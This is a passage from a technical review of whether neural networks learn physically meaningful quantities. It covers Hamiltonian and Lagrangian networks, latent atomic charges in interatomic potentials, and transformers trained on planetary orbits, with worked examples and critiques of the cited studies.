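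The first term has the form of the true potential, *q*₁*q*₂/*r*. The others do not depend on position or momentum, so they produce no force. Because such terms can be any function of the particles' fixed charges and masses, Cranmer and colleagues could not test the match with the simple linear fit they had used for forces.

The size of the first term is harder to explain. The simulation's potential has a coefficient of 1, or 0.5 if the sum counts each pair twice. Shifting the energy by a constant cannot change this coefficient, and the network cannot rescale it when the inputs are the true momenta. Cranmer and colleagues treat the coefficient as an arbitrary constant. Unless the network used different units, a potential this weak would make the accelerations far too small, so the formula is better evidence for the 1/*r* form than for the strength of the interaction.

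The network can also shift energy between the two kinds of terms. In a system of four particles, each particle belongs to three pairs. The network could set *H*self to zero and add a third of each particle's kinetic energy to each of its three pairs. This would leave the total energy of every state unchanged, and therefore the predictions too. Cranmer and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on *H*pair. Training on varying numbers of particles would be another remedy, because in a system of eight particles each one belongs to seven pairs, and the same rule would count seven thirds of its kinetic energy. Networks that divide a molecule's energy among its atoms can similarly divide it in different ways without changing the total.

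Splitting the energy into a kinetic part that depends only on momentum and a potential part that depends only on position leaves much less freedom. If two such splits give the same total, their kinetic parts can differ only by a constant, because the potential parts can't offset a difference that varies with momentum. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) builds this split into the network, so a researcher can read out the kinetic and potential energy separately.

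### Where the better predictions come from

Greydanus and colleagues attributed their network's accuracy to energy conservation. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested and rejected this explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which output the rates of change directly and have no built-in energy. They tested mainly on pendulums with several links, joined by rods or springs, and ran the simulations for 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

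Hamiltonian networks predicted states more accurately overall than neural ODEs, but when each network's energy error was plotted against its state error, both types fell on the same line. At a given accuracy, a Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy no better than a neural ODE. The energy error grew roughly in proportion to time in both.

This is possible because a Hamiltonian network conserves the learned energy *Ĥ*, not the true energy *H*. Gruver and colleagues point out that small errors in the slopes can add up to a large difference between the two functions, so the true energy can drift while *Ĥ* stays constant.

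That conclusion seems too strong for a bounded region. If the error in the slopes is at most *δ* throughout a convex region, *Ĥ* − *H* can differ between two states by at most *δ* times the distance between them. The error in the true energy is then at most *δ* times the region's diameter, however long the simulation runs. The corresponding bound for a neural ODE keeps growing with time. The experiments suggest that this fixed bound was too loose to matter at the simulation lengths tested, or that the slope errors were large in some places.

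Their second test was of the symplectic property. Rates of change come from some Hamiltonian exactly when a certain matrix of their derivatives is symmetric, so Gruver and colleagues trained neural ODEs with a penalty on asymmetry. This pushes the networks towards Hamiltonian motion without computing an energy. Even at the best strength, the penalty barely helped. In systems with more than a few moving parts, networks that obeyed the condition more closely tended to predict worse.

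What did help was second-order structure, meaning that the rate of change of position is simply the velocity and the network only has to learn the acceleration. Many later Hamiltonian networks have a similar structure because they write the energy as

*H* = ½*p*ᵀ*M*⁻¹(*x*)*p* + *V*(*x*),

where *M* is a matrix of masses and *V* is the potential energy. Forces can then affect only the momentum. Adding second-order structure to a neural ODE closed most of the gap, and Hamiltonian networks without it did markedly worse.

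A gap remained for pendulums described by angles. Gruver and colleagues explain that in these coordinates the energy is a much simpler function than the accelerations, so it is easier to learn. The gap disappeared for spring pendulums in *x* and *y* coordinates, where the energy and the accelerations are about equally complicated.

The advantage reversed on more realistic systems. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator with motors and contacts, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every task, and neural ODEs with second-order structure did best. But second-order structure didn't always help, since the plain neural ODE was the most accurate on two of three additional systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

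These results do not fully explain the original experiments. Greydanus and colleagues used a single network for *Ĥ*, so neither their model nor the baseline had second-order structure. Their simplest systems also had only one position and one momentum, so conserving *Ĥ* confines the motion to a curve. A pendulum with four links has a state of eight numbers, and conserving one quantity still allows errors in seven dimensions. Energy conservation may therefore matter for a single spring and have little effect on a long chain.

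In *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale*, Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2026) still accept the original explanation, that built-in conservation laws improve accuracy and stability.

The dispute is about prediction, not about whether *Ĥ* is the energy. A neural ODE with second-order structure may predict just as well, but it has no single number that a researcher can read as the energy. This is a reason to use a Hamiltonian network even when it is no more accurate.

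### Lagrangian networks

Hamiltonian networks need momenta, which are often harder to obtain than velocities. In 2020, Miles Cranmer, Greydanus and others introduced Lagrangian neural networks, which take positions and velocities instead. They learn the Lagrangian *L*(*x*, *v*), usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The motion follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation,

d/d*t*(∂*L*/∂*v*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*.

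The network expands the left side with the chain rule and solves for the acceleration. It doesn't need the momentum as an input because the momentum is defined as ∂*L*/∂*v*. The conserved energy is *v* ∂*L*/∂*v* − *L*.

The disadvantage is that the motion determines the Lagrangian less tightly. Doubling *L* doubles the energy but leaves the motion unchanged. With only one coordinate, the freedom is greater still. For a spring with *k* = *m* = 1, the usual Lagrangian is ½*v*² − ½*x*², but

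*L* = *v*⁴/12 + *x*²*v*²/2 − *x*⁴/4

gives exactly the same acceleration, −*x*. Its conserved energy is the square of the usual one. A Lagrangian network for a single spring can therefore recover the energy only up to an invertible function, unless its design also fixes the form of the kinetic energy. The momentum data that a Hamiltonian network needs are what rule out such alternatives.

### Position-only data and larger systems

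*Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Hamiltonian design but trains the network on positions alone, using velocities estimated from successive positions in place of momenta. Compared with a baseline that predicts the rates of change directly, this lowered the energy error by a factor of 10 for a spring, 2 for a pendulum, about 1,100 for two bodies and about 160 for three. With three bodies, however, the test loss was about 25% higher than the baseline's.

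Xu and colleagues argue that the substitution is valid whenever velocity and momentum determine each other. This condition isn't sufficient. Suppose a spring with constant *k* and no rest length joins two bodies with masses of 1 and 2 on a line. To give the correct accelerations, *Ĥ* would need

∂*Ĥ*/∂*x*₁ = *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ∂*Ĥ*/∂*x*₂ = −*k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2.

Differentiating the first expression by *x*₂ gives −*k*, and differentiating the second by *x*₁ gives −*k*/2. The two results must be equal for any smooth function, so no *Ĥ* can produce this motion from positions and velocities.

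The problem does not arise in most of their experiments. The spring and the pendulum each have one coordinate and unit mass, and the two-body problem reduces to one separation with one mass. In these cases the substitution at most divides the energy by a constant, but with three bodies it works only if the masses are equal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that most realistic systems still lack a rigorous derivation.

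The other recent direction is scaling to larger systems. Friedl and colleagues write that Hamiltonian networks have mostly been limited to systems with two to five dimensions. Graph-based versions handle more particles but assume all particles behave and interact in similar ways. Their own network compresses a large system into a few latent positions and momenta, then learns a Hamiltonian for those. They tested it on a pendulum, a thin cloth and a vortex of particles, and report that it outperformed earlier Hamiltonian networks.

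The compression preserves the Hamiltonian structure by design. The autoencoder learns only how to compress positions, and the derivatives of that map determine how the momenta change. If a latent position is half the original position, for example, the latent momentum is twice the original momentum, so areas in the plane of position and momentum stay the same. The latent positions can be nonlinear functions or mixtures of the physical ones. But because the momenta change to match, the learned function is still the energy of the compressed motion up to an additive constant, without the arbitrary scale that the learned energy had for the pixel pendulum.

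## Atomic charges learned from energies and forces

A Hamiltonian network learns a system's energy from its motion. For molecules and materials, researchers can calculate the energy from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is slow. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that approximates this calculation, taking the elements and positions of the atoms and outputting their total energy. The force on an atom is the negative derivative of this energy with respect to the atom's position, so training can compare both energies and forces with calculated values. These values usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method that also gives the electron density.

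Some of these potentials also compute a charge for each atom, although the training data contain no charges. The charges predict several electrical properties well. But the potentials also include a flexible network that can account for part of the charges' effect on energies and forces, so the design alone doesn't guarantee that the charges are correct.

### Energy divided among atoms

Most potentials compute the total energy as a sum with one term per atom:

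*E* = Σᵢ *Eᵢ*(*Bᵢ*).

Here *Bᵢ* describes the atoms around atom *i*, typically within about 6 ångströms (Å). *Latent Ewald summation for machine learning of long-range interactions* (Cheng, 2024) explains that this form follows from assuming that an atom's energy depends only on its surroundings. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of atoms, and a network trained on small systems can simulate larger ones.

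The network computes every prediction from per-atom energies, but the data determine only their sum. Suppose an atom of element A and an atom of element B have a total energy of −6 electronvolts (eV) at some distance *r*. One network could assign −3 eV to each atom, and another could assign −5 eV to A and −1 eV to B. A network can add any smooth function *g*(*r*) to A's energy and subtract it from B's without changing the total energy or the forces at any distance. Data on larger systems don't remove this freedom, because the network can make the same shift for every A–B pair within its reach. If the system is just two atoms of the same element, they must have equal energies, because the network applies the same function to identical surroundings.

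*Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models* (2023) makes the same general point that only the total is rigorously defined and it can be divided in many arbitrary ways. A learned division can still be physically meaningful. In *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials*, Uhlig, Tovey and Holm (2024) trained potentials on total energies alone and report that the potentials reproduced the atomic energies defined by an independent quantum theory. Noble gases are a favourable case because their atoms interact only weakly.

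### A hidden charge for each atom

A potential with a reach of 6 Å gives no force between two ions 10 Å apart. By Coulomb's law, charges of +1 and −1, in units of the proton's charge *e*, have an energy of −1.44 eV at that distance. Good potentials have errors of a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, so omitting this energy is a large error.

Latent Ewald summation, which Cheng introduced in 2024, adds the missing energy:

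1. A base network computes the description *Bᵢ* of each atom's surroundings.
2. One small network turns *Bᵢ* into the short-range energy *Eᵢ*, and another turns it into a hidden charge *qᵢ*.
3. A fixed formula computes the long-range energy from all the charges and positions.
4. The model adds the short-range and long-range energies, and training compares the total and its forces with the reference values.

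For an isolated molecule, the formula is

*E*long = (1/4π*ε*₀) Σ *qᵢqⱼ* erf(*rᵢⱼ*/√2*σ*)/*rᵢⱼ*,

summed over all pairs of atoms. Each atom also contributes a term that depends only on its own charge, which the short-range energies can absorb. In the formula, *ε*₀ is the electric constant, *rᵢⱼ* is the distance between the atoms, and *σ* is a width, usually 1 Å. The error function erf rises from 0 to 1. With this width, the formula gives 68% of the Coulomb energy at 1 Å and 99.7% at 3 Å.

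Simulations of liquids and crystals usually repeat a box of atoms endlessly in every direction. Ewald summation adds up the electrostatic energy of such a system as a sum over waves:

*E*long = (1/2*ε*₀*V*) Σ e^(−*σ*²*k*²/2) |*S*(***k***)|²/*k*², with *S*(***k***) = Σⱼ *qⱼ* e^(i***k***·***r***ⱼ).

Here *V* is the volume of the box, ***r***ⱼ is the position of atom *j*, and i in the exponent is the square root of −1. The vector ***k*** gives a wave's direction, and its length *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. The sum covers the waves that fit in the box, down to a minimum wavelength. *S*(***k***) measures how closely the arrangement of charges follows each wave.

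The hidden charges affect the energy only through these formulas. Cheng's original version allowed several hidden numbers per atom and used four. Kim, King and colleagues (2024), in *Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces*, allowed only one per atom, which they could interpret as a charge. Kim and Cheng (2025), in *Long-range electrostatics for machine learning interatomic potentials is easier than we thought*, found that extra numbers barely changed accuracy for water.

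Kim and Cheng also advise against training on charges from DFT. DFT gives a continuous cloud of electrons, and different methods of dividing it among the atoms give different charges.

### Tests against quantities absent from training

Kim, King and colleagues first used simulations with charges they had set themselves. In a gas of 64 positive and 64 negative point charges, the learned charges were nearly exact after training on only 10 arrangements. For potassium fluoride dissolved in water, where each of the four elements had a different charge, a couple of hundred arrangements were enough.

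Real molecules have no unique atomic charges to compare the learned charges with, but they do have a dipole moment, Σ*qᵢ****r***ᵢ, which describes the separation of positive and negative charge, and a quadrupole moment, which adds the next level of detail. On dipeptides, molecules made of two amino acids, the learned charges predicted DFT's dipole moments with an R² of 0.993 and its quadrupole moments with an R² of 0.954. Their average dipole error was 0.089 *e*·Å, compared with 0.063 *e*·Å for charges that a standard method derived directly from DFT's electron density. The two sets of charges differed considerably on individual atoms, although both predicted the moments well.

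A more demanding test uses the Born effective charge, which is the change in the total dipole moment *P* when one atom moves. For motion along a line, it is

*Zᵢ* = d*P*/d*xᵢ* = *qᵢ* + Σⱼ *xⱼ* d*qⱼ*/d*xᵢ*.

The first term is the charge the atom carries as it moves. The second appears because moving one atom can change the charges of all atoms. Suppose two atoms 2 Å apart have charges of +1 and −1, and both charges grow in size by 0.2 for each ångström of extra separation. The Born effective charge of the positive atom is then 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. In three dimensions, each atom has nine such numbers, one for each combination of directions. Unlike an atom's partial charge, these numbers are physical observables.

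In *A universal augmentation framework for long-range electrostatics in machine learning interatomic potentials*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) added hidden charges to four base networks. For dipeptides, the predicted Born effective charges matched DFT with an R² of up to 0.97. The predictions were also accurate for liquid water with all four networks.

Zhong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning interatomic potential can infer electrical response*, tested harder materials. For water at twice its normal density and 2,000 kelvin, the typical error in the Born effective charges was 0.136 *e*. For lead titanate, a crystal with a permanent electric polarization, it was 0.586 *e* when the motion and the dipole were in the same direction, and 0.257 *e* otherwise. The larger error is substantial, even though the ions' nominal charges have magnitudes between 2 and 4 *e*. The model did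 correctly predict that the crystal's Born effective charges are much larger than these nominal charges. Part of the error may come from the reference charges, because Zhong and colleagues calculated them with a different version of DFT from the one used to train the model.

Infrared spectra test the charges and the simulated motion together, because vibrating atoms absorb infrared light when they change the dipole moment. The predicted spectrum of liquid water had its main bands at the right frequencies, including one near 200 cm⁻¹ from the stretching of hydrogen bonds. That band disappeared when Zhong and colleagues recalculated the spectrum from the same motion with fixed charges of +1 for hydrogen and −2 for oxygen. They scaled every spectrum to the same area, so the comparison tests the shapes of the spectra but not their absolute strengths.

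In another test, Kim, Wang and colleagues trained a model only on molecules and small clusters and used it to simulate liquid water. It reproduced most of the spectrum, but the band from stretching oxygen–hydrogen bonds was at too high a frequency. They attribute this to treating the nuclei as classical particles in the simulation.

In *Polarizable atomic multipoles for learning long-range electrostatics*, Park and Kim (2026) give each atom a hidden dipole and quadrupole as well as a charge, and let charges and dipoles respond to the surrounding electric field. They train the model only on energies and forces, and report that it gives accurate Born effective charges and infrared spectra.

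### What energies and forces leave free

The formulas contain only products of two charges, so reversing the sign of every charge leaves the energy unchanged. Researchers choose the sign from chemical knowledge, for example that the oxygen in water is negatively charged.

Setting the scale of the learned charges also requires outside information. In a material, electrons shift quickly in response to a charge and weaken the force between charges by a factor *ε*∞, the high-frequency permittivity. Zhong and colleagues therefore interpret the learned charge as the physical charge divided by √*ε*∞. In a vacuum *ε*∞ is 1, so the dipeptides needed no correction. For water it is about 1.8, close to the square of the refractive index, so the learned charges must be multiplied by about 1.3. For lead titanate it is 7.5, and the multiplier is 2.7. Kim and Cheng point out that an interface between two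 materials has no single value of *ε*∞, so it isn't clear how to convert the charges there.

The charges can be determined from interactions between distant groups of atoms. If two groups are too far apart for the short-range network to model their interaction, their interaction energy determines the product of their charges. With three such groups, the three products determine each charge, except that all the signs could be flipped. For example, if the products are −2, −3 and 6, the charges must be 1, −2 and −3, or −1, 2 and 3.

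Kim, King and colleagues' test on a positive and a negative molecule shows the limitation of having only two groups. The charges learned from the energies were 0.83 and 1.09 in size, and their product of about 0.9 was close to the correct value of 1. Both charges became 1.01 in size after the researchers subtracted the average charge from every atom, but this correction depended on knowing that the pair was neutral.

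The charges of individual atoms within a group are less certain. A molecule's effect at long range depends mainly on its total charge, dipole moment and quadrupole moment, and many sets of atomic charges give the same values for all three. This may be why the dipeptides' moments were accurate even though their atomic charges differed from the standard ones.

Ibrahim (2026), in *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials*, analysed this freedom and found cases in which the charges were wrong. One test used a cluster of sodium and chlorine with a total charge of +1, and the same cluster with a neutral sodium atom removed, which left the total charge unchanged. The learned charges added up to about +0.2 for the first cluster and −0.8 for the second. Each atom's charge depended only on its surroundings, so removing the sodium atom also removed its learned charge,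 and the rest of the cluster could not compensate.

Ibrahim then shifted all the charges in each cluster equally so that they added up to +1. With this correction built into training, the energy error fell only from 0.58 to 0.42 meV per atom. Potentials can therefore predict energies well even when their charges add up to the wrong total. Even with the correct total, some chlorine atoms had positive charges, and the clusters' dipole moments pointed in the opposite direction to those calculated from DFT-derived charges.

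The results for water were better. Models trained separately with and without the correction learned almost the same pattern of charges, with correlations of 1.00 on one data set and −0.98 on another. The scale of the charges differed by a factor of 1.18 on the first and 0.72 on the second, and this difference would carry over to the Born effective charges. In principle, the forces between distant molecules fix the scale, but Ibrahim explains that they constrain it only weakly in training boxes about 1 nanometre wide.

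### The bypass problem

SciNet's decoder received nothing about the observation except the latents, so an accurate network had to use them. In a potential with hidden charges, information about the atoms also reaches the output through the short-range network. This creates a bypass problem, in which a flexible component running in parallel with a physical one can learn the effects the physical one was meant to model.

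Suppose a short-range network has a reach of 6 Å, and the training data contain two ions with charges of +1 and −1 at distances below 5 Å. Two models could divide the electrostatic energy differently:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned charges | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Energy from the charges at 4 Å | −3.6 eV | −0.9 eV |
| Energy from the short-range network at 4 Å | 0 | −2.7 eV |
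| Total at 4 Å | −3.6 eV | −3.6 eV |
| Total at 10 Å | −1.44 eV | −0.36 eV |

The models agree on all the training data and differ only at distances that the short-range network cannot reach. In both, changing a charge changes the output exactly as Coulomb's law requires, so an intervention on the charges alone would not reveal the error. The charges could even all be zero. Ibrahim notes that training can get stuck there, because the energy depends on products of charges and so the loss has no slope with respect to them, and therefore started training from small random charges.

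The reach can be much longer than 6 Å because many base networks pass information from neighbour to neighbour in several rounds. Kim, Wang and colleagues give a reach of up to about 20 Å for one of these networks, whereas a training box of 64 water molecules is only about 12 Å wide.

Their tests on a pair of gold atoms on magnesium oxide show that a network can bypass the hidden charges. Aluminium atoms more than 10 Å away determine whether the gold pair is more stable upright or flat. According to DFT, the flat position has 0.935 eV more energy than the upright one without aluminium and 0.067 eV less with it. A base network with a reach of 5.5 Å predicted 0.419 eV more in both cases. With hidden charges, it predicted 0.919 eV more without aluminium and 0.057 eV less with it. But networks with a long enough reach could also distinguish the two cases without charges.

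For water, the Born effective charges were accurate whatever the reach of the base network, which suggests that the base networks did not model the electrostatic energy in place of the charges. This may be because the Coulomb formula captures that energy with one number per atom, while a base network would have to learn it separately for many arrangements of atoms. The result is evidence about how training went, and the design does not guarantee the same outcome elsewhere.

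### Limiting the flexible part

Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, studied the bypass problem in autoencoders whose decoders contain an incomplete physical equation. For a pendulum with friction and an outside force, the decoder solves

d²*θ*/d*t*² + *ω*² sin *θ* + *f* = 0,

where *θ* is the angle and *f* is a neural network that has to supply the friction and the outside force. One latent should hold *ω*, which sets the frequency of small swings. The neural network *f* has its own latent, and a second neural network with two more can alter the solution afterwards. Together they are flexible enough to produce most of the motion even if *ω* is wrong.

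Takeishi and Kalousis added three penalties to the loss:

- The first penalizes the difference between the full model's output and its output with the neural networks switched off. This discourages the networks from doing what the equation could do.
- The second trains an early stage of the encoder to turn each recording into the swing that the equation alone would produce.
- The third uses simulated swings. The researchers choose a value of *ω*, solve the equation without the neural networks, and train the encoder to recover *ω* from the result.

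The table gives the average absolute errors on test data:

| Model | Error in the angle | Error in *ω* |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 0.438 | no *ω* |
| Equation only | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Both, without penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Both, with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 |

Without penalties, the combined model reproduced the motion well but got *ω* badly wrong. The penalties corrected *ω* without making the motion less accurate. The corrected estimate was not noticeably more accurate than the one from the equation alone, so the penalties mainly stopped the neural networks from making it worse. The first penalty mattered most for *ω*, which had an error of 0.889 without it.

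Takeishi and Kalousis also changed the latent for *ω* while keeping the others fixed. With the penalties, the generated swings were closer to those of a real pendulum with the new *ω*, which is direct evidence that the model used the latent as intended.

They repeated the experiment on a substance that spreads out while a current carries it along. The equation in the decoder described only the spreading. The penalties reduced the error in the spreading rate from 0.258 to 0.0095, while the error in the reproduced data rose slightly, from 0.0404 to 0.0437. In this case the second penalty mattered most, since the error in the rate was 0.199 without it.

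The first penalty would not suit interatomic potentials because it pushes the flexible part of the model to contribute as little as possible. Here that part is the short-range network, which has to account for chemical bonds that the Coulomb formula cannot describe. Limiting the network's reach is more appropriate. In Kim, King and colleagues' tests on a gas of point charges, models with hidden charges learned more efficiently when the base network had a shorter reach.

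Enforcing the total charge, as Ibrahim did, removes another error that the short-range network can hide. Schmiedmayer, Rittsteuer and colleagues (2026) trained atomic charges directly on Born effective charges in *Scalar machine learning of tensorial quantities*, but they still needed a similar constraint because their model did not automatically keep materials neutral.

Researchers can also add electrical data to the training of a potential. When Zhong and colleagues further trained their lead titanate model on Born effective charges from DFT, its larger error fell from 0.586 to 0.384 *e*. The improvement for water was modest because its charges learned from energies and forces were already accurate.

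## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Unlike the potentials with hidden charges, which combine a flexible network with a physical formula, an unconstrained network has only the flexible part. The most common unconstrained network is the transformer, which processes a sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer keeps a vector of numbers for every item in the sequence and updates it with information from earlier items, a step called attention. The context length is the number of recent items the network can use, which determines how much of a planet's past orbit is available for predicting its next position.

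Two studies tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits learns gravitational forces. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found no sign that it does. In February 2026, Ziming Liu and three co-authors reported that a transformer represents the force if its context is only two positions long.

### Accurate orbits from positions alone

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and one to ten planets that don't affect one another. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance between Earth and the Sun), so the network had to predict the next bin. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, the items in these sequences. It received no velocities,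 masses or forces.

The transformer predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, but guessing that every planet stays where it was would already score above 0.998. The comparison of squared errors is more informative, as the transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's for the next position and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

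A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to infer from limited data. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up a system's state, which determines its future. If a network has learned to think of orbits in terms of this state, it should use the state when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues test this with an inductive bias probe, which works on orbits as follows:

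1. They create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. Every example pairs a sequence of positions with one number, which is a linear function of the state. The function differs between data sets.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each data set, meaning that they continue its training on the new task.
3. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs *x* and *x*′, they measure how similar the predictions are:

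*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −(1/100) Σ (*m*ₖ(*x*) − *m*ₖ(*x*′))²,

where *m*ₖ is the copy trained on data set *k*.

5. They repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the positions, and compare the two sets of similarities.

Suppose three copies predict 1.0, −0.4 and 2.2 for one input and 1.1, −0.5 and 2.0 for another. The mean squared difference is 0.02, so the copies respond to the two inputs in nearly the same way. If the predictions for the second input were −0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the difference would be about 3. If a transformer extrapolated from the state, its differences would be small or large for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle's. The orbit transformer instead often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

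A low score on Vafa and colleagues' probe doesn't show that a network trained on orbits is missing the state. They argue that the probe is insensitive to equivalent representations because it depends only on whether two inputs have the same state. That is true for a board game with a finite number of positions, but the new tasks for orbits are linear functions of particular coordinates. A network could instead store the size, shape and orientation of each orbit and the planet's place on it. These contain the same information about the motion, but velocity is a complicated function of them, and 100 examples may be too few to learn it.

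The results for the board game Othello also suggest caution. A transformer trained on Othello games scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But after fine-tuning to predict which colour had more tiles, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. A network with a poor score can therefore still contain a lot of reusable information about the state.

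### Fine-tuning on forces

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true vector at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The transformer's predictions for the remaining points were poor, and many of the predicted forces did not point at the Sun. The oracle, which also had no law of gravity built in, did well by finding the two labelled states most similar to the current one and predicting from their forces.

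They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in 10,000 systems, each with one planet, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula from the transformer's predictions | Formula from the oracle's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
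| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(*m*₂))) | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment doesn't support this, because the five samples were random draws from the same test data and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula fits those predictions, so the search ended on a different poor formula each time. The oracle's results show that the search can find the right law when the predictions follow it.

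The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle received the planets' masses directly. The masses differed by a factor of up to 10,000, and, as in the solar-system study, a planet's own orbit barely reveals its mass. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but the transformer would have had to memorize a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems.

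Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose orbits do reveal both masses. The formula was still wrong, *m*₁/e^*r*, so missing information about mass cannot fully explain the error. They contrast their result with the solar-system graph network, which recovered Newton's law of gravity but had his laws of motion built in.

### From bins to coordinates

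In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues trace part of this failure to the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a vector called an embedding. These vectors start out random, so neighboring bins such as 3,000 and 3,001 are initially no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict coordinates from the trained embeddings and found an R² of about 0.86. With coordinates spread over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, although each bin is only 0.014 AU wide.

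Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", because a network cannot compute gravitational force without distances. But the transformer predicted positions far more precisely than 11 AU, so it must have encoded them precisely in some form. The probe shows only that the embeddings do not encode them linearly, and later layers could convert them to a linear form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map nonlinearly.

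Using fewer bins helps. On a simpler task with sine waves, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that coordinates did worse because small errors build up when a network predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. Their simulated planets fell into the star or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which forces the network to cope with errors in its input. With the best noise level, coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

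### Two positions or a hundred

For these experiments, Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did. A single planet moves around a fixed star, and the product of the gravitational constant and the star's mass, *GM*, is always 1. The orbits have average radii (semi-major axes) between 0.5 and 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8, and the time step *Δt* is 0.2.

They trained transformers with different context lengths and applied linear probes to every layer, using one set to predict the force and another to predict the parameters of the orbit's ellipse. These parameters are the ellipse's long and short axes and a vector that points towards the closest approach and whose length grows with the eccentricity. The table gives approximate scores from the best layer.

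| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 32% of the quantity's spread, compared with 3% for 0.999. At intermediate context lengths, the scores changed gradually from one pattern to the other. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as two different solutions to the same task. In their interpretation, the short-context network works out the star's pull at the planet's current position and uses it to update the motion, while the long-context network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. They call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, because Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses.

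For an undisturbed planet and a star of known mass, the two solutions use equivalent representations, because the planet's position and velocity can be computed from the ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it, and vice versa. Prediction error on clean data therefore cannot distinguish the two solutions, but adding noise can. Extrapolating in a straight line from two positions gives 2 × current − previous, which multiplies the noise by √5. At a noise level of 0.1, the best in one test, the extrapolated position would be off by about 0.22 in each coordinate, while the star's pull changes the position by only 0.04 per step at a distance of 1. A network that can average over 100 positions has a clear advantage, and the ellipse parameters are suitable for averaging because they never change.

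A sudden push to the planet would test this interpretation. A force-based network should predict the new orbit after two new positions, while a network that averages over the whole past should take longer to adjust.

### The force as a difference of positions

The high score for the force at a context length of two is less surprising than it seems. If the acceleration changes little over two time steps, it is approximately

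(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / *Δt*².

The table shows this for a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and *Δt* = 0.2.

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Previous position | 0.9801 | −0.1987 |
| Current position | 1 | 0 |
| Next position | 0.9801 | 0.1987 |
| Straight-line guess, 2 × current − previous | 1.0199 | 0.1987 |
| Next position − straight-line guess | −0.0399 | 0 |
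| Same difference divided by *Δt*² | −0.997 | 0 |
| True acceleration | −1 | 0 |

A transformer with a context length of two receives the previous and current positions and outputs the next one. These are the three positions in the formula, so if the prediction is accurate, the force per unit mass is almost a linear function of the network's input and output.

The bottleneck is the input, which gives the network only four coordinates for each orbit, too short a history to fit an ellipse to. Liu notes in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion* that a simple network that receives both positions at once can trivially predict the next position by continuing in a straight line. The rest of the task is to add the acceleration multiplied by *Δt*². Any accurate network's output must include this effect, however the network calculates it.

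This also makes the force easy to decode. The output is close to a linear function of the last layer's activity, and the input positions may remain readable there too, because each layer of a transformer adds to a running total instead of replacing it. A linear probe that can read all three positions can combine them into the force, even if the network never calculated the force separately. The probe needs accurate predictions, because dividing by *Δt*² multiplies an error in the predicted position by 25.

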